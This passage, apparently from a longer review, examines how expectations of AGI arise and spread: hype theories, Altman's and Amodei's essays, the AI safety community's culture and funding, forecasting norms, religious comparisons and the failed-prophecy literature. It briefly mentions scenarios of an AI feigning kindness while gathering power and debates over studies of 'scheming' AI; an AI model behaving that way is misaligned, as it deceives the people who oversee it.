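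Even where the trough correctly describes who is confident, we can't use it to judge who is right. Auticous expected enthusiasm for AI to cool gradually, partly because driverless cars would take longer than the press suggested. "Edmond Intelligendson" saw a danger of another "AI winter", a collapse in funding after disappointment. Auticous was right about the cars, but investment in AI and its capabilities both grew enormously over the next few years. These specialists knew the technology's weaknesses from daily experience, which probably made the coming progress harder to see.

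### Company visions of the future

Companies and governments also describe the whole society a technology is supposed to make possible. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim named these descriptions sociotechnical imaginaries, which they define as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can bring about. They mostly studied states, such as South Korea and its plans for nuclear energy. Barkett extends the idea to AI companies, which, unlike elected governments, don't answer to voters for the futures they promote.

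Barkett compared two essays by the heads of competing companies. Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, is about 1,000 words long. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October, is about ten times as long. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, which involves reading closely for how a writer's wording, structure and omissions make some arrangement of power seem natural. Barkett examined each essay separately and then looked for common features, reasoning that those shared by two rivals with such different styles probably come from their companies' positions as well as their personalities.

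Barkett finds the same four moves in Altman's and Amodei's essays. In "self-exemption", the writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it on. Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, then forecasts a doubled human lifespan and cures for most mental illness. "Teleological naturalization" means presenting AGI as the next stage of history when it results from choices by companies and investors. Altman places the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and reduces decades of disputed and expensive research to "deep learning worked". "Qualified acknowledgment" means admitting a risk and quickly fitting it into the optimistic story, as when Altman raises the loss of jobs and then says that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. The last move is "implicit indispensability". Amodei mentions Anthropic only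 twice, but the future he describes depends on someone building what Anthropic builds.

Barkett's analysis works better for Altman than for Amodei. Barkett suggests a fair test for telling self-exemption from ordinary caution, which is whether the caution narrows the claims that follow. Amodei's caution seems to do so. He lists five things that would hold back even a very intelligent machine, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data, and he relies on such limits when he settles on a tenfold acceleration of biology rather than a hundredfold one. Barkett accepts that the list is a real attempt at analysis, but thinks it makes the optimistic numbers look calculated. Barkett also counts Amodei's closing hope of playing "some small role" against him, on the grounds that the rest of the essay cancels its modesty. If bold claims count as grandiose and modest ones as cover,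 it is hard to see what Amodei could have written to pass the test.

Two essays are also a small sample, and Barkett had no comparable company whose leader writes differently. Both essays were meant to describe AI's benefits, so it isn't surprising that they give less attention to risks. Amodei did not give his 25% estimate of things going very badly until a year later. Barkett concedes that imitation or shared commercial pressure may explain part of the resemblance, and acknowledges having no evidence on how readers responded. That gap is important because an imaginary is by definition collectively held, and the essays show only what two chief executives wanted other people to imagine. Barkett's complaint is that Altman and Amodei have too much say over a future that everyone else will have to live in, not that they are wrong about AGI.

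### Deep hype

Ordinary hype is short-lived. Excitement rises, investors rush in for fear of missing out, and disappointment often follows. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI has produced a longer-lasting "deep hype", based on promises to transform civilisation at some vague point in the distant future. Almost nobody can check such promises now, so attention and investment can continue for a long time.

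Vagueness also makes a promise easier to rescue from failure. People who have promised AGI can change what they mean by it, which is harder to do with a narrowly defined technology such as insulin, Belsunces Gonçalves's example. They can also be uncertain about what AGI is, what it is for, when it will come, what it will be worth, and how it will affect government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Technologists fill these gaps with what Belsunces Gonçalves calls "sociotechnical fictions", imagined scenarios that people don't recognise as fiction because they come from science and engineering. These scenarios give venture capitalists, who fund young companies with uncertain prospects, a story to invest in.

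This is a plausible account of how belief in AGI can survive missed dates. It fits the company leaders less well. Amodei and Altman have given dates only a few years away, and critics can hold them to those dates if everyone can agree on a definition of AGI. The account also doesn't fit Open Philanthropy well, because it needed no return on its grants. Belsunces Gonçalves also describes AGI's champions as rejecting democratic regulation, but many of the people who take AGI most seriously have asked governments to regulate it.

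The word "hype" is also a problem because it implies that the promises are inflated, which can't be shown now if nobody can verify them yet. To call them overpromises, we need a separate reason to think AGI is unlikely or distant, such as evidence about the technology. An analysis of how people talk about AGI can't provide that reason.

### Promises that come true and promises that only raise money

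All these theories explain how a promise attracts resources. Whether those resources fulfil the promise depends on what the obstacles are. For AI, a large part of the obstacle has been computing power, which money can buy. Investors who expect better models pay for more chips, the chips help to produce better models, and those models attract more investors, so the promise has helped to fulfil itself. Forecasts of AGI are therefore partly forecasts of investors' confidence. If investors lost confidence, progress would probably slow even if nothing had changed in the science.

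Money was less effective in xenotransplantation, where patients' immune systems rejected the organs and doctors feared that animal diseases might spread to people. By the early 2000s, one of the people Brown and Michael interviewed thought the field was in a long decline and wondered whether it would ever have a second phase. It did have one, and in January 2022 surgeons in Maryland gave a patient a heart from a genetically modified pig. He lived for about two months. Dismissing the technology in 2003 would have been correct for the next decade but too pessimistic about the decade after that.

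European governments and companies backed HD-MAC, an analogue system for high-definition television, and gave it up in 1993 as digital television overtook it. High-definition television still arrived, but the commitment to HD-MAC was wasted. Something similar could happen with AGI if the data centres now under construction turn out to suit the wrong kind of system.

Expectations can delay work. "Wolfgang Swarmroboter", another of Galanos's interviewees, recalled researchers discussing whether to wait for faster computers. If computers double in speed every two years, a calculation that would take eight years on today's machine will take four on the machine available two years from now, so someone who waits for that machine will finish in six years instead of eight. Waiting only works if other people keep buying and improving computers in the meantime.

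Other promises only raise money. Brown and Michael point out that a confident claim can raise a company's share value at once, without requiring anyone to deliver later. Entrepreneurs may collect their gains and move on to the next technology, leaving investors, patients and governments to bear the losses if it fails. A high valuation is therefore poor evidence that a promise is coming true. The results of the spending are better evidence. In AI, the money has paid for systems that complete much longer software tasks than earlier systems could a few years ago. AI promises have thus done more than raise money, but this progress doesn't show that further spending will produce AGI.

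### Who benefits and whether it is true

AI companies profit when people believe AGI is near, but it does not follow that AGI is not near. A company that makes a vaccine also profits when people believe the vaccine works, and we find out from trials whether it does.

A speaker's interests affect how strong their prediction is as evidence. Someone who thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by a certain date hears a chief executive predict that it will. If the executive would be 95% likely to say this when it is true and 90% likely when it is false, the listener should raise their estimate only to about 21%. The same prediction from someone who would be 95% likely to make it when it is true but only 30% likely when it is false should raise the estimate to about 44%. The executive's interest makes the prediction nearly worthless as evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to go below 20%.

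The same discount applies to sceptics, who may have books to sell or reputations that depend on AI disappointing people. Discounting everyone with something to gain may leave few people to listen to, which is a good reason to prefer evidence that doesn't rest on anybody's word, such as how models perform on tasks that outsiders choose and score.

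## How does a community build the expectation into its worldview?

Many people who expect transformative AI have no product to sell, and they acquired the belief along with friends, a vocabulary and often a career. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., *First Monday*, 2024) describes how this happens. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, discovers the community's web forums and decides to spend her career reducing the risks of AI. She takes a job building language models and reads the forums' safety papers in her spare time. Eventually she notices that the community that shaped most of her big decisions is also influencing journalists, academics and governments.

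Ahmed told Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that she began the work in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. She had known its members since graduate school as a tight-knit group outside the mainstream, and she wanted to see how money would change the group.

The study is a qualitative description, with no survey or experiment. Ahmed and her colleagues trace the origins of effective altruism, AI safety and the idea of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. They argue that the groups interested in these ideas have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with clear shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The term is neutral and would also fit cardiologists. According to the abstract on the website of Princeton CITP,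 a centre for technology policy, they worry that this community fuses its moral convictions with its claims to knowledge. People who want to do as much good as possible and think AI may end humanity within twenty years can use that forecast to decide what to work on. If they change careers because of it, they then have a personal stake in its being right.

"Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" examines four "sites" where the community forms and spreads its beliefs: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Newcomers meet the arguments on the forums, and career advisers direct them to courses and jobs. Forecasters turn the arguments into dates and probabilities, which advisers and grantmakers use to decide what is urgent. That urgency brings money and recruits to research, and researchers post their papers on the forums for comment. Competitions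 pay people to attack or defend the forecasts, and later newcomers read the best entries.

A small LessWrong contest, *Competition*, offered a $200 prize for comments that changed the forecast of Rohin, an AI safety researcher. He rated each comment from 0 to 5 by how much it changed his thinking, and a lottery weighted by those ratings picked the winner. The organisers hoped to learn whether a busy researcher could delegate some of his reasoning to a crowd.

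This account would also fit medicine, which has its own training, journals, grants and prizes. Institutions that reinforce each other will spread a true belief as readily as a false one. The study also deliberately does not examine other communities, so it cannot show that this one is unusually closed. A better test of that is whether its members can encounter and consider contrary evidence.

### Paying for disagreement

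In September 2022, Nick Beckstead of the Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaking body, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for changing the fund's mind about AI. He acknowledged that the whole subject might be "a misguided sideshow". The fund gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, the fund estimated a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of its potential. Anyone who moved the 2043 figure down to 10% or up to 45% would win $500,000, and anyone who moved it below 3% or above 75% would win the full $1.5 million.

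This was a serious offer, but the fund did not plan to read everything. Beckstead expected a winning argument to attract a lot of positive attention, or to reach the fund through people it trusted. He also said experts who disagreed would be more persuasive if they seemed comfortable with subjective probabilities. Readers with limited time can hardly avoid such filters, but the filters favour critics who sound like members of the community. As a check, superforecasters chosen by Good Judgment could award prizes to entries the fund had wrongly passed over.

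The experiment never finished because Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November. Beckstead, who had resigned, wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy held a similar contest the next year and received 135 entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). It also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a report on an earlier forecasting tournament, as part of its search for challenges to its own worldview. This spending suggests that the community wanted more than agreement, though acting on the criticism is harder than paying for it.

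### Norms for stating beliefs

Members of these communities expect each other to put numbers on their beliefs. This guards against vagueness, because someone who says AGI "could well" arrive by 2035 can claim to have been right whatever happens. *Forecasting and estimation*, a guide for effective altruists, recommends recording predictions, checking them once the answers are known and looking for systematic mistakes, which is good advice for questions that get answered.

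A number can make a guess look like a measurement. Beckstead's announcement presented its probabilities as the fund's "current position", but a footnote explained that they were his own and didn't necessarily represent the team. He also explained how he reached them. He pictured the yearly chance of AGI falling in a straight line from 2022 to about half that level in 2100. If the total chance by 2100 is 60%, this gives almost exactly 20% by 2043. The two figures look like separate findings but are closer to one judgment, so their agreement adds no evidence.

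People also repeat probability estimates without the qualifications that came with them. "P(doom)" began as community slang for a person's probability that AI will bring disaster. According to Hendrix, Senator Chuck Schumer went around the room at one of his AI forums and tried to get everyone's P(doom). Unless people agree on what "doom" means and set a date, their answers are as hard to compare as forecasts of an undefined AGI.

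Another custom is to begin a post with its "epistemic status", a line such as "written in an afternoon, based on conversations and no data". This stops readers from mistaking a hunch for a finding, and it lets people share half-formed ideas that they would never submit to a journal. But the label gets lost when somebody else quotes the conclusion. It can also become an excuse, since a writer who has admitted low confidence loses little by being wrong.

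Betting makes it costly to say things one doesn't believe. Beckstead called his probabilities "fair betting odds", meaning that he would be about equally willing to take either side. At 20%, he should be as happy to buy as to sell a $20 ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2043. But $20 invested at 4% a year grows to about $44 over twenty years. If the ticket paid only at the end, someone who believed the 20% would pay about $9 for it, and an observer who read the price as a probability would get 9%. Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect even if they're right. People therefore bet mostly on questions that will be settled soon, and a good record on those may earn them more trust about AGI than it should.

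Prize money can also make forecasters secretive. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize, where the organisers had to require each participant to post at least three comments. One top-ten forecaster on the site admitted to commenting less over time because sharing insights helped competitors. Forecasters who share give an advantage to rivals who keep quiet, so the most secretive should rise in the rankings over time.

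Publishing without journal review avoids delay. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years elsewhere. Delay matters more the sooner you expect AGI, so the people with the shortest timelines have the strongest reason to skip outside review, even though their claims may need it most.

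Forum comments can partly substitute for peer review. They are fast and often detailed, but they come from people who chose to read that forum. *Against EA community received wisdom*, a post by a member, defends peer review because almost every academic discipline has adopted it and governments rely on it when they can. The post argues that the people who built those institutions were about as good at the job as effective altruists are and have been doing it for longer. This is a fair point, but peer review may also have spread because universities needed a way to award jobs. Peer review in computer science is in poor shape, and Transformer reports that overworked reviewers increasingly hand the task to ChatGPT.

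Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on making AI behave as intended. Nine substantively discussed their limitations or remaining risks. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This is consistent with a community that is better at admitting doubt than at having other people look for mistakes. However, a new paper usually can't cite a replication of itself, and Navaie coded all ten papers alone, without a comparison group from the rest of AI research. With only ten papers, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%.

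### Who joins and who leaves

A community's average confidence in transformative AI can rise without anyone changing their estimate, if confident people are more likely to join and stay. Suppose 1,000 students take an introductory course on AI safety. Half of them, the doubters, give transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, and the other half, the believers, give it 50%, so the average is 30%. If one in ten doubters and half of the believers go on to work in the field, it gains 50 doubters and 250 believers, whose average is about 43%. If half of those doubters and a tenth of those believers leave within a few years, the average among those who remain is 46%.

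A newcomer who takes the 46% as the verdict of people who have studied the question will be misled. The average may also fall without any member becoming less confident, if the field starts recruiting people who had never thought about AGI. To find out whether members have changed their minds or the membership itself has changed, researchers have to survey the same people repeatedly, as LEAP does, and track who drops out.

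Recruiting also encourages more recruiting. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post, describes the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that if you bring in two people like yourself, you have doubled your impact. The post points out that if everyone followed this advice, nobody would do any research. Recruiting people "like yourself" is also a problem because people who recruit among their friends will mostly find people who already agree with them.

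Friendship can keep doubters in the community. Ahmed has met people wearing effective altruist clothing who told her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." If they answer surveys honestly, their presence lowers the community's average confidence in those ideas. But friendship may also make them reluctant to argue, because a person whose housemates and colleagues all expect AGI soon has a lot to lose by publicly changing their mind.

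Some leave anyway. Émile Torres spent about ten years in these circles, often working on AI safety, and is now one of their fiercest critics. When such a person leaves, the community loses the objections they could have raised in everyday conversation. Others leave because they are less worried than their colleagues. After three people left a forecasting organisation to found an AI startup, casebash urged such organisations, in *casebash's Shortform*, to be more careful about whom they hire. He conceded that a range of views helps to counter bias, but he thought the departures had damaged trust and made the organisation harder to fund. An organisation that followed this advice might screen out opportunists, but it might also screen out honest forecasters who think the risks are small. Its published estimates would then become more alarming because of its hiring, even if nothing about AI had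 changed.

### The split between safety and ethics

The word "safety" also helps to mark the community's boundary. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI is AI safety research. By that definition, work on biased hiring software belongs in the field, but they find that safety researchers and organisations often talk as if the field were narrower. Researchers who study bias, accountability and other present harms usually call their subject AI ethics, and many of them think talk of extinction distracts from people AI is already hurting.

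In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the two research communities are. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had written with whom. Of the collaborations they counted, 83.1% were within one community. Their figures imply that random pairing would have given about 51%, so the communities are much more separate than chance would explain.

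Some of Roytburg and Miller's other results are weaker than they sound. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connect only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers, modestly below the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random. They also call the links between the camps fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths across. But the figure is 52.9% with random labels, so most of this dependence comes from how co-authorship generally works.

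Their sorting also hides authors who fall between the camps. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both lists. The published percentages are consistent only if each collaboration joins members of two camps, so these mixed authors were apparently left out or assigned to one side. The study also excludes preprints and forum posts, which make up much of what the community in Ahmed's study writes. It may therefore overstate the split among academics and understate how separate that community is.

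### The argument about insularity

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argues more broadly that the AI safety field has isolated itself from outsiders. Its reporter Celia Ford describes a field whose members train, find funding and publish within their own circle, and often live with, date and hire each other. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, told her that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew. That is surely true, but it puts people he has never met at a disadvantage. *Most smart and skilled people are outside of the EA* puts the rationalist and effective altruist communities at about 20,000 people by a generous estimate, or one in every 400,000 people.

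Funding also comes from a small circle. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. METR, whose time horizons many forecasts rely on, has hired people from Coefficient and from 80,000 Hours, and its founder came from a leading AI laboratory. These ties are a reason for more researchers to reanalyse METR's tasks, as Fithian did, though they don't make its measurements wrong. Disclosure would help, but Ahmed says she and her colleagues have seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. She adds that some of the computer science professors the Future Fund paid thought of the money as just another grant.

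The best evidence that insularity has done harm concerns research methods. People who study language processing complained to Ford that the many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers, seldom engaged with the main academic venues and so kept reinventing existing methods. Ford also quotes researchers who fear that studies of "scheming" AI will repeat the mistakes of those who tried to teach apes language fifty years ago. They worry that a small group of authors who expect dangerous AI soon may read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

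Readers of Transformer replied that much of this was out of date. One wrote that most graduates of MATS, a leading training programme, publish at a main conference, and that the British government's AI Security Institute has worked hard to involve traditional academics. Another said that recruiters now advertise on LinkedIn and that safety researchers work in laboratories, governments, startups, nonprofits and universities, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. A third thought insularity was necessary to get anything done and considered academia useless.

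The replies make a convincing case that the community recruits from beyond one circle of friends, since applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. They are less convincing about money, because new recruits often train in programmes funded by the same few donors. Nobody in the exchange offered a measure of how insular academia is, so the comparison with it remains a guess. Coefficient Giving, itself part of the community, is also the main funder of Transformer, which published one of the better criticisms of the community.

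### A community that expects something more ordinary

Ahmed's study appeared in a special issue edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society. In the same interview with Hendrix, Metcalf predicted that AI's future would be "much more mundane" than AGI's champions suppose because business practices and market needs would limit it. People who share his expectation have built a community in much the same way.

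*Abstracted Away* (2026) describes how three scholars who felt alienated among computational AI researchers looked for people who would take their concerns seriously, and found mentors and a group of critical scholars based at Stanford. After one of the three hosted a reading session on a paper that traces the quest for AGI to eugenic ideas, they walked to work together and talked about their alienation as a group for the first time. They had hoped that such a community would help them become the scholars they wanted to be, and a young rationalist could describe finding LessWrong in nearly the same words.

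They have adapted peer review too. Burrell and Metcalf gathered papers that other venues had rejected or that had not found a venue, partly because reviewers thought them too negative about the AI community, and had the authors review each other's work in a process designed to be supportive. This guards against reviewers who protect a field from criticism, but it has the same weakness as a safety forum: the reviewers share the outlook of the people they review. Burrell remarked that in her community "optimism has become a dirty word", and an optimist would probably find it as hard to stay there as an AGI sceptic would in a Berkeley group house.

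The two communities state their expectations differently. Metcalf gave no date or probability for his mundane future, so no one can score it, whereas Beckstead's 20% by 2043 will eventually count for or against him. But critical scholars also make many claims about present harms, which people can check now.

The camps are also less clearly divided than their quarrel suggests. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously while rejecting AGI as the sole focus. People who agree about AGI can also want opposite things from it. The writer Jasmine Sun told Qureshi, an interviewer, about a man at an AI workshop who feared that people, whom he called "the monkeys", would still be in charge after AGI. He and the safety researchers around him expected the same technology, though Sun did not think his view was common in the laboratories.

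## Is the expectation a secular religion?

Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, told Religion News Service that people who expect the same technology but want opposite things from it can look like rival denominations. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan partly accepted the comparison, saying that Lutherans most hate other kinds of Lutherans. Others use religious comparisons as an insult. After a man threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home in April 2026, Marc Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", meaning people who warn that AI could kill everyone. The philosopher Émile Torres thinks Andreessen belongs to the same religion as the people he blamed.

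### An old story about the end of the world

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with Jewish and early Christian writings about the end of the world in a 2008 article called "Apocalyptic AI". In both he found people who feel trapped in a flawed world and expect a perfect one to replace it, which they will enter in better bodies. Early Christians expected God to create the new world and raise them from the dead, while Moravec and Kurzweil expected evolution and technical progress to bring it about and people to copy their minds into machines.

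Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extends the comparison to people who fear AI. Thelot describes six steps common to most apocalyptic stories: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of troubles, a moment when humanity may not survive, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the corrupt present is one of weak bodies and limited minds, and the prophecy is of a superintelligence. Workers lose their jobs and society falls into disorder. A machine with the wrong goals threatens everyone, a few researchers work out how to control it, and the survivors live in abundance, perhaps forever. Thelot also likens a machine that pretends to be kind while it gathers power to the Antichrist.

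The full pattern fits fewer people than this suggests, because Thelot has combined two groups. Andreessen expects the utopia without much of the danger, and someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone expects no utopia. The pattern best fits people who think both outcomes are possible and that skilled people can determine which one happens. Dario Amodei is a good example, having forecast both a doubled human lifespan and a 25% chance of things going very badly.

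The most openly religious idea from these communities is "Roko's basilisk". In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, built to do as much good as possible, might punish anyone who knew it was possible but did not help create it. It might even recreate dead people to torment them. The argument resembles Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible penalty for disbelief is infinite, and some forum members said they had heard it before in Sunday school. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, banned discussion of the idea, saying that it had caused some readers psychological damage. The idea frightened a few people, but the post is poor evidence of what most members believed, because Yudkowsky tried to suppress it.

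Most people who hold the expectation would reject the word "religion". In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 84.2% of those who answered the question held no religious views. Geraci and Thelot describe something that could take religion's place, so the survey result doesn't refute them.

### TESCREAL

In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping beliefs that they think drive the race to build AGI. It stands for transhumanism (using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind), extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (merging with technology and spreading through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority). It is a critics' term, and the people it describes mostly use it when objecting to it.

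Some of the evidence is historical. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist, and Gebru and Torres argue that eugenic attitudes run through all seven beliefs. They also point to people and institutions that the movements share, and to what believers have written. They quote the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who predicted "scientific 'future magic'" beyond present imagination, in a passage reproduced by Globaia, a website that lays out the seven beliefs. Goertzel also expected people who merged with technology to gain most of what religions promise, so the comparison with religion does not come only from critics.

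After leaving the evangelical faith of their childhood, Torres took up transhumanism, which they say filled "a religion-shaped hole". Looking back, they compare the singularity to the Rapture, AI catastrophe to the last judgment, and freezing the dead so that later technology can revive them to resurrection. Their story is good evidence that the belief can replace a religion for someone, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

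Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is highly polemical and leaves out strands of AI's history that don't fit it. The objection is serious because machine learning also grew out of university work in statistics, psychology and neuroscience. Brennan objects to the claim that transhumanists such as Yudkowsky favour human extinction, and calls him one of the most "anti-death" people they have met. Part of that dispute is whether a copy of Brennan's mind in a computer would still be Brennan. Torres thinks even the best outcome of the race to AGI would eliminate our species. Torres is therefore also predicting catastrophe, and belongs to a small group with an urgent warning, which fits several of Thelot's steps.

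The link to eugenics is weaker evidence against the expectation than it seems. In *Beginning the intelligence age*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, the religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns points out that eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century. Statistics developed alongside it, and nobody concludes from this that averages are misleading. Van Geuns takes the phrase "secular religion" seriously, but as "not a gotcha but a guidepost". She reads Andreessen's repeated "we believe" as a creed, and she notes that Altman thanks earlier generations for building the "scaffolding" of progress, which presents everything before AI as preparation for it. Francis Galton similarly hoped in 1904 that eugenics would become a religious tenet of the future. Her method helps explain why these promises appeal to people, but she doesn't offer it as a test of whether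 they are true.

In October 2025 the journalist Will Douglas Heaven compared AGI to a conspiracy theory instead, in an article for *MIT Technology Review*. He traced how a fringe idea came to dominate an industry, and argued that it persists for some of the same reasons as conspiracy theories. Believers can adjust it when events contradict it, they think they see a truth that others have missed, and they hope for rescue from the world's troubles. Heaven admitted that the analogy was imperfect. Conspiracy theorists usually think that powerful people are hiding something, whereas the heads of AI companies announce their plans publicly. His point about adjusting the belief is the strongest, and it matches Belsunces Gonçalves's argument about vague promises.

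### The night the saucers did not come

If the expectation works like a religion, we want to know what believers do when a predicted date passes and the event hasn't happened. For decades the standard answer came from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that beings from space sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. No saucers came at any of the times the group expected them. Early on the 21st, Martin reported a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that there would be no flood. Her followers, who had turned most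 reporters away until then, began calling the press themselves.

According to the book, the prophecy's failure left committed members more convinced than before and eager to recruit. The book attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with what one has done. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy can reduce the discomfort by admitting a terrible mistake, or by finding a reason the prophecy was right after all and persuading others to agree. Scholars later applied the idea to the early Christians.

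In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) checked this story against Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, including a newly unsealed box of the researchers' notes. He found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, had sent her prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of them printed it, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of a magazine. The group was also planning a book, and Laughead had pressed visiting teenagers to accept that they were among the 144,000 people who would be saved.

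The researchers had also interfered far more than they admitted. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority called "Brother Henry", and he encouraged them. On the night itself, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out of the house. Laughead followed him and, at Riecken's request, gave a long speech about keeping faith. Riecken then went back in and announced that his doubts were gone, and Martin brightened and wrote the message cancelling the flood. Another observer faked messages from space and helped turn away a psychologist who had come to check on the Laugheads' children. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* estimates that the researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group.

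The group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and the twenty-four volumes of her later teachings neither defend the prophecy nor repeat the message that called it off. Kelly calls this recanting, which seems a little strong, because saying she never meant it literally is also a way to avoid admitting an error. Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been picked up instead of their bodies, and Kelly found no record that he or his wife ever formally recanted. The group also had other reasons to break up. Martin fled because people were threatening to have her committed to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children.

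Kelly's strongest argument concerns the interference. Even if every member had become more devout, nobody could separate the effect of the failed prophecy from that of Brother Henry. The researchers' own accounts also conflict. According to the 1956 book, only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in Michigan were heavily committed. A year later, Festinger wrote that Martin's group of 25 to 30 had "believed completely" in the messages.

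### Replies to Kelly

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly had focused too narrowly on recruitment. Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the flood failed to come, and later travelled to Latin America to study messages from aliens. Kelly anticipates this objection and argues that only belief in the specific prophecy should count, since *When Prophecy Fails* applied that standard to other sects. He is right about what the book claimed, but Gulyas's point is relevant to AI because a person can drop a date and keep the worldview that produced it.

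After the journalist Shayla Love wrote in the *New Yorker* that new research had "all but debunked" the UFO study, the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones accused her of leaving out the experimental evidence for dissonance. They are right that one bad case study can't refute a theory that researchers have tested in many other ways. They add that the theory never implied that belief always grows stronger after a prediction fails. The 1956 book set out five conditions: believers must hold the belief deeply, have taken steps for it that are hard to undo, hold a belief that events can plainly refute, recognise that events have refuted it, and have other believers around them. These conditions make the theory more precise but also harder to test, because when a group gives up its belief, the theory's defenders can say that one of them was missing.

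People who expect transformative AI often meet dissonance theory's conditions of commitment to a belief and support from fellow believers. They seldom meet its condition that the belief be clearly refuted, because few of them have named an event that must happen by a particular day. The theory therefore predicts little about most of them so far.

### What usually happens to failed prophets

Other researchers had looked for the increase in recruiting that Festinger and his colleagues reported after a failed prophecy, and mostly did not find it. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied a Pentecostal group whose predicted apocalypse did not happen, and found that the group did not rush to recruit. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed dates reduced their recruiting. Yet many scholars continued to believe that religious groups usually survive such failures.

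Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that the most common outcome of a failed prophecy is the end of the group, and that survivorship bias has hidden this. Suppose 100 groups predict the end of the world and 80 of them collapse when it doesn't come. Historians find all 20 survivors, because those groups publish magazines and answer letters, but find only ten of the groups that collapsed. They would conclude that two thirds of groups survive, when the true figure is one fifth. Kelly also rechecked the cases in an influential 1985 review by J. Gordon Melton. Of five groups that Melton cited as survivors, two had fallen apart immediately, one had lost a large share of its members, and the fate of another can't be verified.

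Some groups survive failed prophecies. Leland Jensen, who led a small Bahá'í sect, set twenty dates for Armageddon or lesser disasters between 1980 and 1995. Kelly finds that groups do better when their prophecies come from a source that many other people accept, such as the Bible, than when they come from a leader's private revelations. AI forecasters mostly argue from published trends that anyone can examine, so by this reasoning their communities would probably survive a missed date, though that would not show that they had been right.

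Yudkowsky had relied on the 1956 book himself. In a 2007 essay, "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", he tried to explain why a group might become more fanatical after its prophecy failed. Physicists can cool a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of those that remain. Yudkowsky suggested that a failed prophecy likewise drives out the members with the most doubts, which raises the average conviction of the rest. He sensibly concluded that groups should tolerate mild dissenters, because they restrain everyone else.

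The arithmetic still holds, as it does for doubters who leave AI safety. But Yudkowsky's main example fails, because Martin's followers disbanded instead of becoming a smaller and fiercer group. The essay was part of a series teaching people to reason better, and for years its readers had no obvious reason to doubt a famous study that fitted what they already believed about cults.

### Resemblance and truth

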